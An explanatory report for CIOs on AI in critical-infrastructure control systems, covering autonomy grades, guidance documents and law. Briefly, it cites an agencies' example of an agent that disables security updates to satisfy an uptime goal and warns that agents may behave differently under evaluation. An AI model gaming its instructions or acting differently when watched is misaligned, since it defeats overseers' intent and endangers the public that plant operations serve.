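# Guidance for CIOs on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure: What It Recommends and Where It Falls Short

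## Industrial control systems and the AI placed in them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. Small industrial computers control most of their minute-to-minute operation. The companies and public bodies that own these systems have begun to connect machine-learning models to those computers, and governments, standards bodies and analysts have published guidance on reducing the risks. Its readers include the chief information officer (CIO), who runs an organisation's IT, and the chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for its security. Neither job usually involves running a pump or a turbine, and the guidance is hard to understand without some idea of how a plant works.

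### The control loop

A hypothetical water utility draws water from a river, treats it and pumps it to a town. One of its tasks is to keep a little chlorine in the water all the way to the tap. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the pipe, compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to an actuator, in this case the pump that injects the chlorine, and the next measurement shows whether the correction worked. Engineers call this a control loop. Operational technology (OT) is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, whereas information technology (IT) handles data.

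The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, explains that control loops can be nested, with one loop calculating the setpoint for another, and that their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Plants often add AI as a slow outer loop that changes the PLC's setpoint and leaves the PLC in place.

The utility has dozens of loops, at the treatment plant, pumping stations and distant reservoirs. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software polls each site, perhaps every five seconds or once a minute, and shows the readings on screens in a control room. A control-room operator watches the screens for alarms and can send new setpoints to the PLCs. "Operator" alone means the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure. Plants on a single site often use a distributed control system (DCS), which does a similar job to SCADA.

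A hazardous process may also have a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. NIST says these systems are used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. A water utility may rely on something simpler, such as a switch that cuts the power to the dosing pump.

### Rules, predictive models, language models and agents

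In December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document defines AI broadly enough to include ordinary automation, but concentrates on newer kinds of software because they raise harder safety and security questions.

Rule-based automation carries out instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, such as starting the second pump if the reservoir falls below two metres. An engineer who wants to know why the pump started can read the program.

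A predictive model finds patterns in past plant data and uses them to forecast or classify. K-water, South Korea's national water company, uses such models to dose chemicals. Its staff used to test the water in a laboratory, look up a reference table and set the dose by hand, and could take more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the software that replaced this process. It reads the raw water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity and sorts the water into one of ten types. A model for the current condition, such as heavy rain or excess algae, predicts the dose, and the equipment injects it. For chlorine, the models predict how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate on the way. The system repeats its analysis every one to five minutes.

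A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to a prompt. Its makers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation matters much more in a command to a valve than in a summary of a maintenance report.

An AI agent, usually a language model with access to software tools, plans a series of steps and carries them out. Suppliers use the word more loosely. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a 2026 product as an agent because it learns from the results of its own adjustments, the older sense of the word in machine learning. The product tunes chemical doses, pump curves and air blowers. It is much more like K-water's models than like a program that can decide how to reach a written goal.

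### AI at each level of the Purdue model

Engineers often draw an industrial network as a stack called the Purdue model, with the equipment that touches the water at the bottom and the office systems at the top. The joint principles place AI in this stack as follows.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and ASD’s ACSC list | In the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models and for spotting deviations | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
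| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar computers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state | A PLC that notices a dosing pump behaving oddly |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, control-room screens | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff | A warning that a pump is drawing too much current |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past measurements) and production software | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to staff | A forecast of bearing failure; a suggested pump speed |
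| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data together, for example to detect threats | Drafting work orders, comparing energy bills with pump data |

As a rule of thumb, predictive models work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. DC Water, the utility that serves Washington, is one example that fits this pattern. It uses AI agents for repetitive office jobs such as tracking lists of people to contact, according to *An AI series* (2026), a feature from the American Water Works Association.

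The table omits other AI systems that are already in use. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a language model that explains control logic to staff at two gas-fired power plants, running on site on computers cut off from outside networks. The table also has no entry for a model that continually resets doses and pump schedules across a whole plant, as K-water's normally does. Elsewhere in the document, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution with "active" AI that directly influences control, so they clearly expect it to be used. A CIO who treated the table as a complete list would miss the systems that can do the most harm.

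### How a plant differs from an office network

A fault in the dosing loop can send a town too much or too little chlorine, while a fault in the utility's billing software delays some bills. NIST therefore puts human safety first in OT and protection of the process second, whereas an IT department would start with the confidentiality and integrity of data. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

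Industrial control systems also differ in timing, because many control loops need an answer within a fixed interval, every time. A cloud-hosted model that usually replies in two seconds and occasionally in twenty would seem quick in an office but would be useless in a loop that cycles in milliseconds. It might be adequate for a chlorine setpoint that changes every five minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC note more generally that timing limits vary widely between sectors and matter more once the AI takes part in control.

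Plants also run continuously, so staff often cannot restart a computer to fix it and must plan outages days or weeks ahead. The supplier and the plant both need to test a software update before it is installed. Some control computers run operating systems that no longer receive security patches. NIST puts the usual life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for IT. It also says that a supplier may withdraw support if the owner installs other companies' software without its approval, which rules out many standard security tools.

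An AI project therefore has to work with old equipment. The controllers may store data in formats that no modern tool reads, and they may have no spare memory for encryption or logging. AI companies, meanwhile, replace their models every few months. The utility could easily go through several generations of model during the life of one PLC, and each replacement is the kind of software change that plants try to make rarely.

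### Where the CIO's authority ends

Control engineers, rather than IT staff, usually manage control networks. In the Purdue model, the CIO's authority covers levels 4 and 5 and tends to end around level 3, where plant data crosses into the business network. The exact boundary varies by organisation.

NIST expects the CIO or chief security officer, along with the chief executive or chief operating officer, to accept complete responsibility for the cyber security of the OT system and for any safety incident or equipment damage that a cyber incident causes. A CIO can therefore be accountable for a PLC that nobody in the IT department is allowed to touch. To address this, NIST recommends a team with at least one IT specialist, control engineer, control-room operator, network security expert, manager and member of the physical security staff. CISA and ASD's ACSC want the chief executive and the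 CISO committed to AI governance, with OT, IT and AI experts involved, but their list of key stakeholders does not include the CIO.

AI makes the split a bigger problem because deploying it takes both halves of the organisation. In the water utility, the CIO's department would probably buy the model, host it and store its training data, while the plant engineers know which chlorine sensor reads high after heavy rain. Fu and Gabriel, who work at the turbine maker GE Vernova, describe a case where the two sides talked late. To teach their assistant a plant's control logic, they first had an AI model reconstruct it from 6,979 pages of PDF printouts. The job took 3.1 hours on four data-centre GPUs, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct. They then consulted the controls engineers and learned that the authoring software could export the same logic in structured form.

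### Four grades of autonomy

The danger an AI system poses depends less on the kind of software than on how far it can go before a person intervenes. A simple predictive model that controls chlorine dosing can do more damage than a sophisticated language model that only answers questions. A CIO therefore needs to know which of four grades a system falls into: it advises, acts after approval, acts alone within fixed limits, or plans and acts alone.

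**The AI advises.** The utility's model shows a suggested pump speed and chlorine dose on a control-room screen, and nothing changes until the operator enters the values. GE Vernova's assistant is a real example, since it explains the control logic but does not operate the equipment. Fu and Gabriel first tried an agent that planned its own searches through that logic. In the version they deployed, fixed software does the searching, and the language model only explains the results and interprets questions that the software cannot classify.

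In Shenzhen, a large AI model has worked in the city grid's control centre for a year. It checks switching instructions in under a minute, a task that took a dispatcher about 30 minutes. It also suggests responses to faults and filters alarms. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026), reports that one dispatcher's daily load fell from an average of 750 signals to fewer than 50. The figures come from the grid company. Filtering still counts as advice, but it is a strong form of advice because dispatchers cannot overrule the model's judgement about an alarm they never see.

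**The AI acts after approval.** The utility's software prepares the command, the control-room operator approves it by pressing a button, and the software sends the new setpoint to the PLC. Guidance documents rely heavily on this arrangement, known as a human in the loop, but no industrial operator seems to have published a clear account of running a plant this way in 2025 or 2026.

The closest example of the second grade comes from the Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials. Before January 2022, it spent six months testing an AI system on a purification tower where staff had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* recounts that staff reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. Because staff entered the changes themselves, the AI was strictly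 still giving advice. ENEOS also treated this arrangement as a step towards automatic control. That may be why the second grade is so hard to find, since approval starts to look like a formality once people have approved the same kind of change for six months.

**The AI acts alone within fixed limits.** The utility's model now writes a new dose to the PLC every few minutes, within a band the engineers have set, and the control-room operator sees the change afterwards. This grade is in ordinary commercial use. At the drinking water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, an agent adjusts the setpoint for coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, within guardrails that plant staff manage. The supplier's page, RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, claims a 13% cut in chemical costs in 2025 and a fall in average response time from twelve hours to one. The AI on ENEOS's tower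 also operates at this grade. It has controlled the valves for more than four years, within rule-based limits and with the ordinary alarms and interlocks still active. Yokogawa, which developed the system with ENEOS, sponsored Control Global's account of it.

K-water is the closest real counterpart to the invented utility, and by far the largest. Shin's slides show AI control of eight treatment processes and a programme that reached 43 plants. They put the savings at about $6.8 million a year, though the biggest share, $3.15 million, comes from cheaper equipment inspection, which is unrelated to dosing. K-water's web page, *AI Water Treatment Plant*, puts the cut in chemical costs at more than 4%, while Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports a 14% cut in chemical use at the first plant. Shin's slides do not state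 what limits apply to the models. K-water fits the third grade because each model has one narrow job, such as setting a dosing rate or a valve opening, and cannot take on another by itself.

Martha White, RL Core's chief technology officer, defends this grade in WaterWorld by arguing that nobody has time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes. That is a fair argument, but it also means that nobody will be checking every five minutes. Her co-founder Ganesh Rao points out that the control-room operator knows when a football game that night will make demand jump, while the agent does not.

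**The AI plans and acts alone.** The utility gives an agent a goal, such as keeping the town supplied with water through a hot weekend at the lowest cost. The agent decides which pumps to run, when to fill the reservoirs and wash the filters, and how much chlorine each change requires. No utility appears to have documented an AI system with this much freedom over a live process.

IoT Analytics' *Mid 2026 industrial AI pulse check* (2026) concludes that industrial agents have moved from giving advice to acting autonomously, but it relies on products from trade fairs, which are better evidence of what suppliers want to sell than of what plants use. Research has gone further than documented practice. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model agent that can change setpoints on a test plant of commercial air-drying equipment, though fixed software first checks every command against a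 list of permitted settings, a range and a maximum rate of change. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which language models directly controlled the climate in greenhouses containing live plants.

Rao told WaterWorld that he does not think "the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm". Even so, K-water announced a collaboration with OpenAI in October 2025. Its aims include language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operations, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025).

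## The guidance documents and their legal force

In February 2026 the trade magazine CIO.com published an article on AI in industrial control, which also ran in Network World as *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026). The article responded to a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2026) that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. It argued that IT leaders had known about the risks for years and "have had guidance on how to mitigate" them, but that autonomous AI had since increased the danger by taking over more controls.

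The article does not name the guidance it refers to. The second half of its claim relies on interviews with analysts, consultants and a security chief, who give no figures for how many plants have handed control to AI. The first half is easier to test because the guidance documents are dated.

### Dating the guidance

The oldest relevant documents are about protecting control systems from attack and were not written with AI in mind. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, began to appear in 2009. It has separate parts for operators, the companies that install and maintain their systems, and equipment makers. A utility can apply the series to a server running an AI model as it would to any other computer on the plant network. But IEC 62443 grades protection largely by the attacker's skill and resources. An AI can set a bad chlorine dose without either, because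 the utility has already given it access to the dosing pump.

NIST first published SP 800-82, its guide to operational technology (OT) security, in 2011 and issued the third revision in 2023. It released a draft of the fourth revision on 21 September 2026 and took comments until 30 November. The announcement, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), lists six groups of changes, including new material on water systems and more detail on network monitoring, but none of them concerns AI.

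General guidance on AI risk is much more recent. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, offers organisations of every kind a four-part procedure (govern, map, measure and manage). It is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses, and outside auditors can certify compliance. A certificate would show that the water utility has an AI policy, named people in charge and a process for assessing risk, but not that the chlorine model is safe, since the auditor examines only the management system.

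The US Department of Homeland Security published AI safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators in April 2024. The guidelines sort risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. A second document, published in November 2024, divides responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector, so that a utility can see which precautions it should expect from its suppliers.

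CISA and ASD's ACSC published their joint OT principles on 3 December 2025, about ten weeks before the CIO.com article. The principles concentrate on the control room, which neither of the other two documents does. The agencies ask critical infrastructure owners and operators to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

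Later that month NIST issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI-specific priorities to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general framework that many organisations already use. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the profile does not replace any existing frameworks. The public comment period closed on 30 January 2026.

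Some general guidance on AI agents predates the article. OWASP, a non-profit that advises on software security, published a guide to the threats agents face in 2025, and Singapore's government released a framework for governing agents in January 2026. In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In April 2026, NIST had announced plans for a profile, or version, of its risk framework written for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes what this profile should contain.

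CIO.com's claim is therefore half true. By February 2026, guidance on securing plant networks had been available for well over a decade, and guidance on managing AI in general for three years. Detailed advice on AI inside OT was only ten weeks old. The Five Eyes guidance on agents did not yet exist, so readers had the least guidance on autonomous AI, the subject of the article's warning.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they argue that few guardrails have emerged to ensure that organisations understand and manage AI's most acute risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and point out that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The two positions are compatible, because the many documents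 that now exist act as guardrails only if somebody follows them or a regulator enforces them.

| Document | Date | Audience | Force | Treatment of AI that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | From 2009 | Operators, installers, equipment makers | Voluntary, though contracts can require it | No specific provisions |
| SP 800-82, NIST | 2011; revision 3 in 2023; draft revision 4 in September 2026 | Organisations with OT | Voluntary for private operators | None among the announced changes |
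| AI Risk Management Framework, NIST | January 2023; under revision | Any organisation | Voluntary | Asks for a means of deactivating a system that performs badly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI | Voluntary, with certification | Same management requirements at every grade of autonomy |
| Homeland Security guidelines | April 2024 | Infrastructure owners and operators | Voluntary | Autonomy appears among the sources of AI failure |
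| Homeland Security roles framework | November 2024 | Operators, AI and cloud companies, civil society, public sector | Voluntary | Divides responsibility; no operating instructions |
| Joint OT principles, CISA and ASD’s ACSC | December 2025 | Infrastructure owners and operators | Voluntary | Agents in scope; caution about AI that directly influences control |
| Cyber AI Profile, NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Users of the Cybersecurity Framework | Voluntary draft | Covers the cyber security of AI in general |
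| Critical infrastructure profile, Sheh and Stanley | Concept note, April 2026 | Infrastructure operators, developers, suppliers | None yet | Agents in scope; no instructions yet |
| Agentic AI guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Voluntary | Agents for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |

### "Super intelligence" in US documents

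The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other official material, but not in statutes. A CIO looking for the latest US guidance now has to search for the new terms.

The order uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI as existing law defines it, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. CISA and its partners had already taken the definition in their OT principles from the same statute. In federal agency language, the new term therefore includes even a small model that forecasts how much chlorine will evaporate from a settling basin.

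Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that, outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. That makes the new documents easy to misread. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, refers throughout to "SI agents". A water company could reasonably assume that this term did not cover the scheduling agent it had just bought, although the definition might well include it.

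The two vocabularies will overlap for some time. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Dickey notes that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts, so supplier questionnaires and state laws may keep using "AI" while new federal papers use "SI". The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose changes to the statutes. In early December, Giella still found both terms on federal websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence", so a Californian utility can expect "AI" in state documents and "SI" in federal ones.

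### What the law requires in the United States

Every document in the table is voluntary for private operators. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which commissioned the Homeland Security guidelines, gave officials 240 days from the guidelines' completion to take steps towards making them, or suitable parts of them, mandatory. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a month after that deadline, and no general federal rule on AI in critical infrastructure has replaced it.

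Older laws still apply, but their reach depends on the sector. Electricity has the strictest regime. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the high-voltage grid, and these become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards contain no special rules for AI, but they cover some AI systems. The central test is whether the failure or misuse of a programmable device would affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. An AI system that adjusts generators in real time would probably meet this test, but one that forecasts next week's demand probably would not.

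For a system inside that boundary, the grid standards govern matters such as who can gain access and how staff control software changes, but not the quality of the AI's decisions. A power company could comply with every access rule and still run a model that performs badly in a heatwave.

American water utilities have no equivalent. A 2018 federal law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computer systems, and to certify every five years that they have done so. The law lets them decide what to do about most of the risks they find.

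Federal rules on the water itself are firmer. They limit the yearly average of chlorine in the distribution system to 4 milligrams per litre. For a utility that treats river water, the disinfectant level in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. These limits apply whether an engineer, a PLC or an AI agent chose the dose, but they don't cover pump speeds. They may be the most useful law the hypothetical utility has, because they translate directly into limits for the software.

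Montana is the exception among the states. Its Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment, but it also covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The organisation deploying the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's AI framework, the ISO standard or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

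This gives voluntary documents some legal force but adds little to their content. NIST wrote its framework for every kind of organisation, from hospitals to online shops, so a Montana utility could consult it carefully and still not know how fast an AI should be allowed to change a chlorine dose.

Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a statute. Crowell & Moring expects that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took reasonable care. After an accident, a utility that had ignored the joint OT principles might have to explain why, even though no law required it to follow them. These are predictions about how courts and regulators will behave, and no case has yet tested them.

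The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks in the United States, and OCC (2026) gives its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use SI, including agents. The framework has sixteen components, among them human approval, suppliers, testing and resilience, and it illustrates how a bank might sort its systems into risk tiers. No American regulator of water or electricity appears to have published anything similar. The government is therefore likely to question a bank about its fraud-detection agent more closely than it questions a utility about an agent that runs pumps.

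### What the law requires in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general law on AI in infrastructure. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for this category were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then are largely exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by a later deadline.

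It is hard to say whether the water utility's dosing model is a "safety component". As adopted, the Act includes any component whose failure would endanger health, safety or property, and a model that can over-chlorinate a town's water seems to fit. But the explanatory text at the front of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment and are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

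A supplier could argue that its dosing model is part of the plant's ordinary operation and so falls outside the category. The utility's lawyers could reply that the plant would keep running without the model, because the PLC would hold the last setpoint, and that an error could make people ill.

It may take a court case to settle the point.

The high-risk category also does not correspond to the four grades of autonomy. A pressure monitor that only warns staff could be high-risk, while an optimiser that changes pump speeds by itself might not be. A CIO who used the Act to decide which systems deserve the most attention could focus on the monitor instead of the optimiser.

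Where the Act does apply, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The utility, as the "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. A utility that builds its own model takes on the provider's duties as well. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

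The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber security law for essential services, is already in effect. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. The directive covers energy, transport, drinking water, waste water and other sectors, but generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover, so it may not apply to a small town's utility. Management must approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, and can be held liable for failures.

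NIS2 has no separate rules for AI in a plant. Like the American grid standards, it applies to the AI server because the server is part of the operator's network. Its preamble mentions AI mainly as a technology that could help detect attacks. A European water company may therefore have to satisfy two laws for one dosing model. NIS2 covers the security of the computer that runs the model, and from December 2027 the AI Act may cover the model itself.

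Compliance may also be harder for AI than for older software. CISA and its partners warn that regulations may require an audit trail of AI-driven decisions even when the operator would struggle to produce a reliable one. A utility that uses a neural network may be able to show an inspector only the inputs and the result.

### No instructions for an agent that runs a plant

None of these documents appears to explain how the water utility could safely run a system at the fourth grade of autonomy, such as an agent asked to keep the town supplied through a hot weekend.

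The gap is much smaller for a narrow model that changes a chlorine setpoint within fixed limits. The utility can use IEC 62443 and SP 800-82 to secure the network, and the joint OT principles to decide whether the model belongs there. It can also treat the model as ordinary control equipment. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CIO.com that an AI system becomes part of the control system as soon as it influences a physical process, and then "inherits the responsibilities of safety engineering". Engineers know how to meet those responsibilities for a device with one output and a known range. Meeting them is harder for an agent that can choose among pumps, valves and filters in an order nobody has specified.

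The joint OT principles cover agents, but their examples place agents in the business network, and their definition of an agent refers to routine tasks and maintenance schedules. The only practical advice in the definition is that error-checking can help keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. For the hot weekend, someone would still have to work out those bounds for every combination of pumps and reservoirs.

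The May 2026 guidance, by contrast, describes agents in detail but concerns their introduction into IT environments. Its scenarios include agents for approving purchases, handling support tickets and installing software patches. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Chlorine dosing is not a low-risk task, so under this advice the utility should not use an agent for it.

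The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is defensible. The agencies point out that the relevant standards are immature and that agents may behave differently under evaluation, which makes a successful trial hard to trust. But they also acknowledge at the start of the document that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities". Operators that have already gone beyond low-risk tasks learn that they should not have, but get little help with running the plant they now have.

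A CIO cannot apply the IT advice to a plant unchanged. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise system uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts, which satisfies its instructions but defeats their purpose. This would be an obvious fault in an office, but engineers at a water plant themselves postpone updates for weeks because a restart could interrupt treatment. The utility would need people who know the plant to tell whether an agent is misbehaving or has learned the engineers' usual practice.

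US agencies also disagree about whether to encourage wider use of AI, or at least about what to emphasise. In April 2026 NIST said that its infrastructure profile would give every sector "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". The following month CISA and the National Security Agency endorsed the advice about low-risk tasks. Both positions could be right if the profile eventually sets conditions for accepting riskier uses, but operators do not have those conditions yet.

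Sheh and Stanley list eight examples of AI that the profile might cover, including agents that respond to cyber attacks and systems that predict and maintain stability, for instance on a power grid. The profile is also supposed to address the sector's need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and for equipment that fails safely. If NIST requires agents to behave deterministically, those built on language models will have trouble complying.

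The concept note is good evidence that the existing guidance is incomplete. It asks contributors to report gaps in practical advice, sources of "confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity", and existing policies that need reinterpreting to make sense for AI in infrastructure. Utilities can send NIST their answers through its mailing list and community of interest.

NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile. Its *Super intelligence* page, last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note.

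## Deciding where AI may be used and what suppliers must disclose

Until NIST publishes its infrastructure profile, each operator has to decide for itself where AI belongs in its plant. The general method comes from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its risk framework. Its four functions divide the work as follows:

- **Govern** settles who is responsible for AI risks and how much risk the organisation will accept.
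- **Map** describes the system, its purpose, its surroundings and the people it could harm.
- **Measure** tests the risks that mapping has found, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage** decides what to do about those risks, including when to switch the system off.

NIST expects most organisations to begin with the govern function and then map, though it sets no fixed order and does not intend the functions as a checklist. Mapping should give them enough information for an initial "go/no-go decision". They decide again in the manage function, once they have measurements. The water utility would make the first decision before it signs a contract and the second before it connects the software to the plant.

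### Listing the AI and naming who answers for it

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that some OT devices now come with AI built in, so an operator may already own AI that it never chose. In Dark Reading's *Feds*, Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer, who used to work in procurement, puts the inventory first because he has to find the assets before he can manage them.

CISA and ASD's ACSC want the inventory to cover AI components and any components that rely on them. The utility's list might have four entries: the model for chlorine and pump speeds, a fault detector that came with some new pump motors, a demand forecast, and a language model that drafts work orders. Each entry should record what the system reads, what it can change, which version is running, and what depends on it. "What it can change" is the most useful because it lets readers quickly distinguish the chlorine model from the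 work-order assistant.

NIST wants executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and everyone's role to be put in writing. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that data owners, model developers and users should know their tasks, partly to prevent arguments about liability after an accident. They compare the arrangement to cloud computing, where the customer and the provider each look after part of the system.

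At the utility, the CIO could be responsible for the contract and the server, and a process engineer for the range of permitted doses. The executive responsible for water quality should make the final decision on chlorine, since a bad dose harms the people who drink the water. The supplier can accept duties and pay damages, but the agencies say that humans remain responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly.

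### Whether the job needs AI

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they pursue a newer and more complex one. The comparison should include the extra hardware and security, and the staff time needed to maintain a model. NIST also tells organisations to consider workable non-AI alternatives.

Chlorine dosing has a good alternative to AI. A PLC can raise the dose in proportion to the flow of water and correct it from the chlorine sensor, using a short program that any control engineer can read. But the program corrects the dose only after the sensor registers a change. A predictive model might detect muddy water arriving after a storm and adjust the dose earlier.

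How much that helps depends on the water source. A utility with a deep well, whose water barely changes from month to month, would gain little. The example utility draws from a river, so it has a better case for AI. But if its main problem is a chlorine sensor that reads high after heavy rain, it should buy a better sensor first, because the model would rely on the same faulty readings.

### Three types of risk

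The Homeland Security guidelines sort the risks by cause. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the definitions, and *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives examples.

**Attacks using AI** are physical or cyber attacks that someone plans, automates or scales up with AI, such as an AI-written message that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The utility faces this risk whether or not it buys a dosing model. Buying one adds to the risk mainly because the supplier will hold plant data that could help an attacker.

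**Attacks targeting AI systems** include tampering with a model's data, interrupting its service and extracting the model. An intruder who made the chlorine sensor read low could lead the model to raise the dose.

**Failures in AI design and implementation** can happen without an attack. Hogan Lovells lists brittle systems, inconsistent maintenance, and too much or too little reliance on AI. A model trained on data from three years of mild weather may fail in a flood. A control-room operator may trust a bad recommendation, or ignore a good one after too many false alarms.

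These types are more useful for finding risks than for choosing protections. A chlorine sensor can read low because of an intruder or because slime has grown on it, and the model may respond the same way to both. A firm upper limit on the chlorine dose protects the town in either case.

The third type is also very broad. It covers every failure without an attacker, from a mistyped setting in a simple model to an agent that finds an unexpected way to meet its goal. The guidelines grew out of assessments that federal agencies made in January 2024. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, those agencies reported that their sectors used AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and saw more complex uses as a future step. A single category was probably adequate then, but it gives little help to a utility choosing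 between a tool that advises and one that acts.

Risks are also easier to sort than to measure. The level of a risk combines the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do. GAO examined the 17 assessments from nine agencies. All of them identified uses of AI, but only one identified the likelihood of the risks, and none fully evaluated the level of risk. This was partly because the agencies had only 90 days and incomplete instructions from Homeland Security.

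Still, a small utility is unlikely to do better, because it has no long record of AI failures in water plants from which to calculate a probability. It is more useful for the utility to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and work out what would happen next.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, recommends much the same. He told Network World that organisations should describe the worst-case behaviour of every AI component that affects operations. His questions include what happens if the system misreads demand, how its sensitivity changes if sensor readings shift gradually, and what stops "runaway behavior" if someone has set a threshold badly. He considers governance incomplete if the team cannot answer them clearly.

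### The agencies' example: a generator

CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate the whole assessment with a fictional organisation that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. Breakdowns cause long outages and high maintenance costs. The assessment lists the operations team, maintenance staff and equipment owners as stakeholders.

The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records, the ability to process large amounts of data in near-real time, and reliable detection. For safety and security, the organisation must protect the data in storage and in transit and log any access or change. Data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. False alarms must also be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

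The project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improves overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of productive use, by 10%.

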